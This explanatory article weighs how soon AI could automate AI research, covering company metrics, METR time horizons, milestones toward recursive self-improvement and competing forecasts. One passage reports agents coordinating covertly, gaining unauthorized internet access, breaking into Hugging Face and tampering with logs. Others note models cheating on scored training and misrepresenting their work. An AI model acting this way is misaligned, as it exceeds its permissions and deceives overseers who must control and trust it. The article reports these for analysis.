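# How close AI is to automating AI research, compared with other work

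## What automated AI research means and how far AI companies say they have come

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to interpreting results, without relying on human researchers. The two most prominent companies in this subject, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), do not claim to have it. They do have agents, which are language models with access to tools. A language model learns from vast amounts of text and code to produce more of both, and the tools let it run the programs it writes, read the error messages and try again for hours. Both companies use agents to help build their next models and have published figures on how much the agents do, almost all of which they measured themselves.

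Automating AI research could create a feedback loop, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which can then do the research better still. Forecasters disagree about how near this is. Some expect AI to take over AI research before most other work, because researchers do it on computers and software can often check the results. Others think AI research is no closer to being automated than any other computer-based work, meaning work in any industry that a person can do entirely through a computer. Still others think AI will need one or more breakthroughs before it can do AI research.

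### One research project in six phases

"AI research" covers much more than having ideas. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, broke the job down into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but in terms too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI sorted its tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses the same phases to classify the work its own researchers hand to agents.

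In a small research project, a team might ask whether a language model learns arithmetic better when its practice problems run from easy to hard than when they come in random order.

In the deciding phase, the team picks this question over a dozen others, sets aside computing time for it, and later chooses whether to continue. Agents do little of this at OpenAI. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced between January and August 2026. That is weak evidence about how well agents can make these decisions, since a good decision may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

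In the design stage, the team turns the question into an experiment. It plans to train two identical small models on the same problems, sorted by difficulty for one model and shuffled for the other. The team has to decide what makes a problem hard, such as having more digits or more steps, how many times to repeat the training so that one lucky run does not mislead them, and how large a difference would count as a success.

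Next, somebody has to build the script that scores and sorts the problems, the problems themselves, and a test set that neither model sees in training. Agents are best known for programming, but OpenAI's success rates for this phase are low. From August to October 2026, its agents succeeded at an estimated 43% of the work of building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate was 29% for creating the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

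Running the experiment means starting both training runs and watching them. If a machine fails overnight or one model's error rate suddenly climbs, somebody must notice and restart the run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 puts the success rate of the company's agents at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. Agents are also good at fixing faults in the internal systems that experiments depend on. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

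Suppose the sorted model scores four points higher. In the analysis phase, a careful researcher asks whether the order caused the gain. The sorted model saw the hardest problems last, so if the test consists mostly of hard problems, it may have done better only because it had just trained on such problems. To check, the team trains a third model, with the hard problems last and everything else shuffled. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks. In the final phase, communication, the team writes up the result, including what went wrong, and recommends for or against trying the method on a larger model. The agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, the highest rate among the phases that TechRadar lists.

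For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Its researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and iXBT reports the company's warning that they may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The 79% rate for monitoring therefore covers only the monitoring tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to delegate.

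The six phases are also just one of several ways to divide the work. An earlier interview study published by Epoch AI, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, also used six areas, but it included studying other people's work and had no separate area for deciding what to pursue. All such lists describe how humans do research. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might make progress in completely different ways, and that AI systems with other ways to share results may not need the written memo.

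### The milestones on the way

Forecasters and companies use a few milestones to measure how far today's agents are from full automation. The table lists them in the usual order.

| Milestone | What the AI systems do | What they leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Speed up parts of a task, such as drafting a script or explaining an error | Driving the work and reviewing all of it |
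| Automated research intern | Carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Choosing and defining the task, steering, judging the result |
| Automated coder | All the programming at an AI company | Choosing the research, and any design or interpretation the systems cannot do |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Research so well that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Whatever people can still usefully add, plus control over goals and release |
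| Full recursive self-improvement | Build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones | Nothing that the process needs |

In the arithmetic project, an automated coder would write the sorting script and the training code with no programmer involved, but it might still not suspect that the test favoured the sorted model. A superhuman AI researcher would have to catch that flaw and have good reasons for choosing the project.

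The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The definition compares AI systems doing research alone with the best humans working without AI. It doesn't address whether humans working with AI would do better than either, so a company could pass this milestone and still have good reason to employ human researchers. At full recursive self-improvement, companies would no longer have that reason, though people might still choose to supervise or stop the process.

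OpenAI's next target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is hard to place on the list. The company describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning (the family of methods behind current AI) and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Such a system could fall well short of the superhuman AI researcher or come close to it. OpenAI also defines recursive self-improvement broadly, as any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, and by that standard self-improvement has already begun. The company reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for the final stage, and wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

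### What a time horizon measures

The most widely used yardstick for agents is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each. It then has a model attempt them all and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because at t = h the chance is exactly one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

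A model's time horizon is measured by how long a human would take to do the task. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish such a task in 40 minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for 16 hours. Companies are not always careful about this distinction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

That value, which METR published in May 2026, is the last usable one. METR gave an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours around it and said the model was at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and its collection has few that take a person more than two working days. Once a model solves most of the long ones, a handful of successes or failures can move the estimate by tens of hours. METR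 therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates became unreliable just as the companies began to make their larger claims. OpenAI has released two more flagship models since May, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

It also covers only part of the job. Epoch AI points out that fine-tuning a small language model is different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. OpenAI's November figures show that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% time horizon of around two to four hours or a little less, compared with at least 16 hours for an earlier Anthropic model on METR's tasks. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the models, the tasks and the judging all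 differ. But a gap in this direction is to be expected, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and come with a scoring rule, while the assignments of working researchers often lack both.

### Where the companies place themselves

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, set the previous autumn. It published no threshold for meeting the goal, such as a minimum success rate. The same post reports that over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. By October they completed 35% of tasks of that length on their own, up from 13% in March. These results are consistent with the claim, since an intern can need steering. But the terms "well-defined" and "under human direction" are so loose that an outsider could hardly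 refute it. OpenAI does gain from looking advanced, though the announcement was not just advertising. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post at the same time calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains that to lead a task, the model must be able to complete most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises. This definition has almost the same wording as level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI published with its task list. At level 0 AI adds nothing, at level 3 it does large chunks under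 close direction and a person stitches them together, and at level 5 it works autonomously with little or no human involvement. No task that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may make the underlying change look more abrupt than it was. The index counts work that has moved from level 3 to level 4, so if many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them up at the same time. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

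OpenAI's other marker is a safety rating. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, and one of the categories is AI self-improvement. The framework's April 2025 version defines "High" as helping OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", amounts to fully automated AI research. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first of the company's publicly released models to reach that level. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it.

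The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests behind the rating. The model had to

- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, from their code and logs
- write a small program that performs a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy
- improve an already trained model at a specified task within a fixed budget
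- build machine-learning models for past competitions, for ranking against reference solutions

OpenAI set the goal in all five tests. They cover much of building, running and analysing, but very little of deciding. thezvi thinks there are too few tests to give a good picture on their own, but that they are enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have its newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, and 27 chose the new model, Infobae reports. The question closely follows the definition of High, but it measures what a few employees prefer, not how much more research they get done. Even at face value, High describes a very good assistant for every researcher, and a company with such assistants could still lack an automated coder.

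### Three things a "small gap" can mean

The capability gap is the difference between what current AI systems can do and what a job requires. Someone who calls this gap small for AI research may mean that few abilities are missing. For example, an agent that could do the whole arithmetic project except notice the flaw in the test would lack only one ability. But even one ability can take a long time to develop if nobody knows how to train for it.

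The claim may instead be about when AI research will be automated. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, chiefly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate. Such a forecast could be right even if AI still lacks many of the necessary abilities, provided that it gains them quickly.

The claim may also be that AI research will be automated before accounting, law or design. That could be true even if automation of all four is decades away. But the order would hardly matter if the gap were short. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher to come before systems that outdo top human experts at virtually every task, but they also see a 35–65% chance that these broader systems will arrive before 2028. On that view, AI research would be automated first by perhaps a year or less.

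Adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a job and AI actually doing it in most workplaces. It depends on cost, trust, law and habit as well as ability. Even inside an AI company, use is uneven. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices the company charges outside customers, while the 90th percentile was $23,000. Some of that tenfold difference must come from the kind of work people do, and some from how far they have reorganized it around agents. The median had been only about $600 in mid-August, but the models also improved over those two months, so it is impossible to tell from the rise alone how much came from new abilities and how much from researchers making fuller use of existing ones.

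## The view that AI research will be automated before most other work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely read case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He described an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with new questions, running experiments, interpreting the results and repeating the process. None of these steps requires a robot. He thought it plausible that models would be able to do the job by 2027.

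By September 2026 the view had more senior support. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI may well take over AI research before most other work. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their one-sentence argument is that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, that a company that automated it would gain a major advantage over its competitors, and that AI companies know more about their own work than about anyone else's. The paper is mainly about what would happen if AI-driven research made AI progress accelerate dramatically, and it does not compare AI research with other occupations to test the claim about which would be automated first.

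In the strong version of this view, AI research is easier to automate than most other work because of what the work is like. In the weak version, it may be just as hard to automate as any other computer job, but it will come first because AI companies are aiming at it and have the data to train for it. If the strong version is right, other jobs could be automated many years later, whereas under the weak version they could follow as soon as the companies turn the same attention to them.

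### Why the work itself might be easier

An agent can do every step of the arithmetic project from the previous section through a computer, from sorting the problems to writing the memo. An agent that designs a chemistry experiment still needs a person or a robot to mix the chemicals. This is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated before laboratory and manual work. But accountants, translators and many lawyers also work mostly on computers, so it gives little reason to expect AI research to be automated before their work. The argument also applies only to software. Better chips and larger data centres have driven much of AI's progress too, and Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

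AI policy writer Dean Ball published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* about nine months before OpenAI's September 2026 deadline for its research intern. He describes AI research and engineering as work like finding optimizations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model, and he argues that much of it is software engineering. If he is right, every improvement in programming agents also improves automated researchers, and no other profession outside software benefits so directly.

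The researchers in Epoch AI's interview study seem to have thought along similar lines. When asked to predict how far AI would automate their work, they all concentrated on software tasks such as implementation and debugging. The two most optimistic expected that within five years agents would turn a plain-language description into a finished experiment. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* suggests, based on how the researchers said they spent their time, that this could automate half or more of their current work. That is a lot, but it might leave out the part that decides whether the research succeeds. Ball does not try to settle this, and instead asks readers to accept his premises so that he can discuss what would follow.

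The case for the strong version depends most on automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a program can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark describes a test in which Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible on an ordinary processor. The score is how many times faster the program becomes. Claude Opus 4 averaged 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

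Chan and colleagues think AI research is unusually well suited to automation because agents can change an AI system, observe the result and learn which changes speed up their own progress. In biology, feedback might be slower, noisier or more expensive. Mathematics may be even better suited, because software can check a proof line by line. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The start-up's system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

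Most research questions have no automatic checker like Lean. In the arithmetic project, an automatic score would have correctly shown the sorted model winning by four points, but the team might still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Training on scores can also teach a model to exploit the scoring. Clark acknowledges that cheating is sometimes the best way to solve a training task, and that training then rewards it. He also notes that one of his examples, writing fast code for AI chips, is unusually easy to check.

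A forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) shows how much could depend on this difference. The author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost double his earlier estimate of around 15%. These two predictions would be hard to reconcile if nearly all AI research were easy to check.

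Failure is also cheap in much of AI research. If an agent's idea for a small training run doesn't work, the company loses some computing time. It can try a hundred ideas at once and keep the best one, which a surgeon or a builder cannot do. The agents themselves are easy to copy, too. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run by dividing the text that its computers can generate in a day by the text that a model produces on a one-day research task. Both are in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

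10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day / 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

They allow for a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's models do, and that OpenAI would give these systems all the computing power it has for running models, leaving none for customers.

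Those researchers would also need computers for their experiments. Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but other effects may appear only at full scale. A full-scale training run can take three months or more, and testing an idea that way is very expensive if it fails. Many of the 20 million might also duplicate one another's work or have to wait for someone else's result.

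AI researchers seldom have to react within seconds, which also favours the strong version, although its holders rarely mention it. In the preceding issue of his newsletter, Clark described Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 web and game tasks in which a late action can cause a failure. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate when the clock ran normally, at 36%. When the testers paused the clock while the models thought, the better ones reached 70% to 80%. Slow thinking is a handicap for an agent that has to buy a ticket before it sells out, but not for one writing a training script or preparing a tax return. The tax return illustrates a recurring difficulty with the strong version, which is that most of the properties that set AI research apart from some jobs are shared by a good deal of ordinary office work. The strong version therefore depends on AI research having more of these properties at once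 than other work does, and on the parts of AI research that lack them being small.

### Why AI companies might automate it first anyway

The weak version can still be true if that turns out to be false. Even if an AI researcher and an accountant are equally hard to replace, an AI company has far better material for replacing the researcher. It has its own code, experiment logs and the discussions in which its staff decided what to try next. Much of this material concerns failures that nobody would publish, and a model may need examples of them to learn when to give up on an idea. The people who build the agents are also experts in AI research, so they can judge the agents' work themselves.

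Companies could gain much of the same advantage in other fields by hiring accountants and paying for access to business records. The advantage would also matter less if the remaining obstacle were a general ability, such as learning from experience, that models couldn't learn from any collection of research logs. The logs also give a model few examples of the biggest decisions to learn from, because a company makes thousands of small changes to its code but can start only a few of its largest training runs in a year.

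The companies want to automate AI research to gain a lead over their competitors, which could grow if each improved system helped to build the next. Saving on salaries is not the motive, since Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at the leading companies in the thousands, a tiny market compared with office work. In May, Clark listed some of the investment and work toward this goal. OpenAI had announced its target for an automated research intern, Anthropic was publishing work on automated alignment researchers, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. Google DeepMind was more guarded, but it too wanted to automate alignment research "when feasible".

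These commitments are good evidence that companies will try to automate AI research, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed, since people have spent large sums on technologies that arrived decades late or not at all. Companies would also have less reason to hurry if they agreed to slow down, as Pachocki has urged. And they could shift effort to other work if customers paid more for agents that handle invoices than for a slightly faster route to the next model.

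Finally, an AI company needs little outside permission to automate its own research. It can give a new agent to its researchers before selling the model to anyone, whereas a hospital that wants to replace a doctor's judgement has to deal with licences, patients, insurers and the doctors. The delay before adoption could therefore be much shorter in AI research than elsewhere. Chan and colleagues add that outsiders might not notice the automation, because existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or don't specify what it has to report.

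The freedom to automate AI research may not last. In the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests began coordinating through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. An incident like this gives both companies and governments reason to restrict agents. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider safety requirements for continued development, isolated networks for some automated research, and limits on how quickly AI's abilities may increase. If governments adopted all of these measures, automation could be more tightly controlled in AI research than in other work, such as bookkeeping.

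The weak version of this view doesn't specify when AI research will be automated. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could fully automate remote work, which is roughly the same as computer-based work. AI research could still be automated first on that timeline. Arguing that it will be automated soon requires evidence about how quickly AI agents are improving.

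### How soon its supporters expect it

Clark's May essay is the most detailed attempt to provide this evidence from public sources. He put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. By this he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor without people. His estimate for 2027 was 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a model well behind the best ones might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. The same week, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

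He based the forecast on many test results and warned that each test has flaws. In one test, agents must reproduce the results of published papers using the original code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. The best score on another test, built from past machine-learning competitions, rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Agents did worse when they had to improve small language models by further training. The best scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the models' own developers.

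These results are mostly about engineering. To extend them to research, Clark argued that AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Occasionally an idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Clark did not think AI could produce such ideas yet, but he expected that even uncreative systems could keep improving themselves, though more slowly.

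This is a strong argument that much of the work is routine, but it is less convincing about how much of that work can go on without the rest. When a large model fails in training, somebody has to work out why and choose among a dozen possible repairs. The successful repair looks like routine engineering afterwards, but that may be because people have forgotten the alternatives. Clark thought that AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was unclear how much of AI research it could automate. He also noted that AI had produced nothing as impressive as Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, in the ten years since, and he counted this slightly against his case.

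Clark's definition makes the forecast easier to fulfil than it may sound. A system could build a successor by following a known recipe with more data and more computers, without choosing an original question. So Clark could turn out to be right before AI can do all of an AI researcher's job. He also says little about which kinds of work will be automated first, since he doesn't compare research with law or accounting. He expects the tools that speed up programmers to speed up everything else AI is used for.

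In October 2026 Clark wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He had previously thought 2028 more likely. He pointed to recent mathematical results that looked creative and to TasteVal, a test of how well models plan experiments and interpret the results. Both were relevant because creativity had been the main thing missing from his argument in May.

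TasteVal fills only part of the gap, however. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) explains that the testers gave the models problems that were already defined and did not require them to train a new AI system. The testers also chose tasks with quick results that were easy to check. On the forecast, the sentence NDTV quotes contains no new probability. In May, Clark's figures implied about a 30% chance that full self-improvement would become possible by the end of 2027, and roughly another 30% chance that it would during 2028. A fairly small shift would make 2027 the likelier of the two years without raising the chance by the end of 2027 above 50%.

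Clark also signed the September paper, which is more guarded. Chan and colleagues write that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to "some tentative extrapolations", and that people should take the possibility of full automation within a few years seriously. The extrapolation uses METR's time horizons, which at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, two years of doubling every three months leads to about 4,100 hours, or two years of one person's work. Doubling every seven months leads to about 170 hours, or roughly one month. Both trends cover only tasks that somebody has already defined.

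The paper lists other reasons for caution. Present systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat and misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 Astra failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days. Systems that score well on tests also don't always make people more productive, and the paper cites a study that found that many AI-written software changes that passed a popular coding test would not be accepted into the real project. Most importantly, according to the paper, there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Without such data, one can't tell whether AI research is close to being fully automated or only mostly automated.

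### What other work would look like in the meantime

If the view is right, there will be a period when agents do most of the research at a few AI companies while most other people's work has changed much less. Automating the work of builders, nurses and cooks would require better robots as well as better models. Many office workers would still have their jobs because their employers had not yet reorganized, or because a customer or regulator insisted on a person. Clark expects trouble wherever fast digital work meets a slow physical process. An AI system might propose thousands of new medicines, but each would still need trials in patients.

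Even a large change could be hard to see from outside the AI companies. Ball argues that AI already improves too quickly for most people to follow, so they might not notice if it began to improve much faster. If most offices look unchanged, that is poor evidence either that nothing has happened at the AI companies or that the strong version of the view is right, since offices may be slow to adopt tools that already work. Testing whether AI research is easier to automate than other work requires comparing what agents can do in each kind of work when people make a serious attempt to use them.

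The view would be less plausible if agents took over most bookkeeping or customer support while AI companies still needed large research teams to decide what to build. Office work could also change even if existing firms change little. Clark expects a growing share of the economy to go to new companies with a great deal of computing power and few employees. An old accounting firm might then keep its staff and working methods for years while gradually losing clients to a competitor with no accountants.

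## The view that AI research is no nearer than other computer-based work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the main case for this view while they both worked at Epoch AI. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs, in many industries, before it can do research without people. They used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, for part of their analysis, so they had not seen the agents of 2026.

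Erdil and Barnett go further than the view requires, since it also includes anyone who expects AI to become able to do an AI researcher's job and an accountant's job in the same year. They argue that research takes a much wider range of abilities than it seems to, and that automating ordinary work is worth more money.

### What a researcher's job requires

In Erdil and Barnett's analysis, much scientific work requires more than the abstract reasoning that current models are good at. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, the American database of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and asked whether a system could do each one with language, logic and mathematics alone, including writing code and reports. By their count, a system could do 6 of the 14, including grant applications and journal articles, but only one of the five most important. It could not handle toxic materials, prepare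 tissue samples or operate electron microscopes. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and much of the work again required either physical presence or complicated use of a computer.

The labels are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, Erdil and Barnett labeled teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning, but not planning a study. Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue. Without the laboratory work, the argument depends on the other abilities they list: using software through its graphical interface, coordinating with colleagues, understanding images as well as text, and keeping a complex project on course for a long time.

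AI researchers do need these abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In the arithmetic project from the first section, working out that a third model would expose the flaw in the test might take an afternoon of reasoning. But somebody has to remember in the third week why the team excluded some problems in the first week, ask a colleague whether the test set has changed, and notice that the project is using up computing time that another project needs.

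Someone organizing an office move or a company audit needs much the same abilities as an AI researcher. Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will also be able to do most other jobs and will already have taken over many of the more routine ones.

That conclusion depends on whether the abilities are general. A person who has learned to run a long project in one field can usually learn to do it in another, but a model may not. An agent might learn from millions of scored programming tasks when to check its work and when to start again, yet fail to do either when it handles an insurance claim. If companies have to train these habits separately for each kind of work, AI research could be automated first simply because they train for it most, as the weak version of the opposing view holds. If the habits carry over, progress towards automating AI research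 should bring the automation of other computer-based work closer at about the same rate.

Other jobs can also demand things that research does not. Critics of the essay replied that a failed attempt does little harm in research, whereas a payroll system that pays one employee in fifty the wrong amount would be useless. This is a good reply as long as somebody can recognize the excellent idea among the bad ones. If the model has to do that too, it must judge ideas reliably, because a mistake could waste months of work and a lot of computing time.

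By mid-2026, some researchers expected judgement to be a bigger obstacle than carrying out the work. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors predicted what would be to blame if an agent failed to produce a good paper. Seven chose creativity and judgement, two chose meta-cognition (roughly, awareness of one's own thinking), and one chose execution. These are predictions from a very small group, but they suggest that Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on keeping long projects on course may already be out of date. Their conclusion could still be right for a different reason, since bookkeeping takes much less originality than AI research.

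### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at things adults find difficult, such as intelligence tests and board games, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people do it slowly and with many mistakes, so it is easier for a machine to beat them at it.

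The paradox supports Erdil and Barnett if machines learn the hard reasoning in research early. The remaining work would take abilities that competent people hardly think of as skills, such as keeping track of a project or realizing that a colleague has misunderstood. Most office jobs need those too, so the difficulty of the mathematics would be a poor guide to how long researchers will keep their jobs.

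It can support the opposite view equally well. AI research involves an unusual amount of mathematics and programming, which people find hard, and requires no dexterity. If machines are best at what people find hard, they should be able to do more of an AI researcher's job than of a receptionist's. Critics of the essay also argued that a model that reasons brilliantly but does little else well would be most valuable in research, because an exceptionally clever researcher may produce many times as much as an average one, while the difference is smaller in many other professions.

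What the paradox implies depends on how much of the work is to be automated. AI research does look close to 80% automation, because that depends on how much of the job is easy for machines. Running research without human researchers depends instead on the hardest remaining task, and how quickly a system can do the rest makes little difference. The paradox does not identify that task, but it is a reason to distrust any ranking of jobs by how clever people have to be to do them.

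### The money in ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett's economic argument is about research of every kind. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that growth to research that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about as much again, which gives a total of

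0.4 / 1.9 = 21%

or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett also compare how strongly the economy responds to more labour and to more research. With 10% more labour, the American economy would produce about 6% more, while they estimate that 10% more research would raise output by about a fifth of that, or 1.2%. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research. Even if research caused all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, which they consider an unsupported assumption, 10% more research would raise output by only about 3%.

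These figures are a good reason to expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work. They do not show that ordinary work will be automated first, because a job can be easy to automate without being worth much to the economy. Erdil and Barnett link economic value to the order of automation by arguing that a firm earns only part of the value its research creates, because others copy or build on it. They therefore expected AI companies to earn more from agents that browse the internet, use commercial software and do standard office tasks than from systems that assist scientists.

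This is less convincing for AI research than for biology, for example. An AI company that finds a better way to train models can use it in its next product before competitors learn about it. Critics added that the first capable agents might be expensive to run, so companies would use them for their highest-paid work. OpenAI's own researchers use agents heavily, which fits that prediction, since few companies would pay as much to help a bookkeeper. But a high price only affects where companies use agents. It does not make AI research easier for agents to do.

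The companies' biggest incentive is the possible feedback loop, which Erdil and Barnett take seriously. Earlier work at Epoch AI suggested that if research effort were all that was needed, a self-sustaining loop in software would be about as likely as not. But AI research also needs experiments, which need computers. The computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they acknowledge it cannot show how much.

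How far the loop could go depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A low value means that adding more of one input soon stops helping unless the other grows too. For labour and capital in American manufacturing, one estimate is 0.7. Suppose the same value applied to AI research, and that researchers and experiments mattered equally at the start. A standard formula then gives the pace of progress as

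P = (0.5 × R^(−0.43) + 0.5 × C^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

where R is research effort and C is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. With C fixed, ten times the research effort makes progress only about 2.4 times faster. As R grows without limit, the first term disappears and P approaches 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. Even millions of AI researchers could not speed up progress more than fivefold without more computing power.

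Erdil and Barnett use the manufacturing figure only for comparison and say they know of no good estimate for AI research. At an elasticity of 1 or more, the formula has no such ceiling. Even if the ceiling exists, it limits how much a company would gain from automating its researchers, not whether it could. A company could replace all of them and still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

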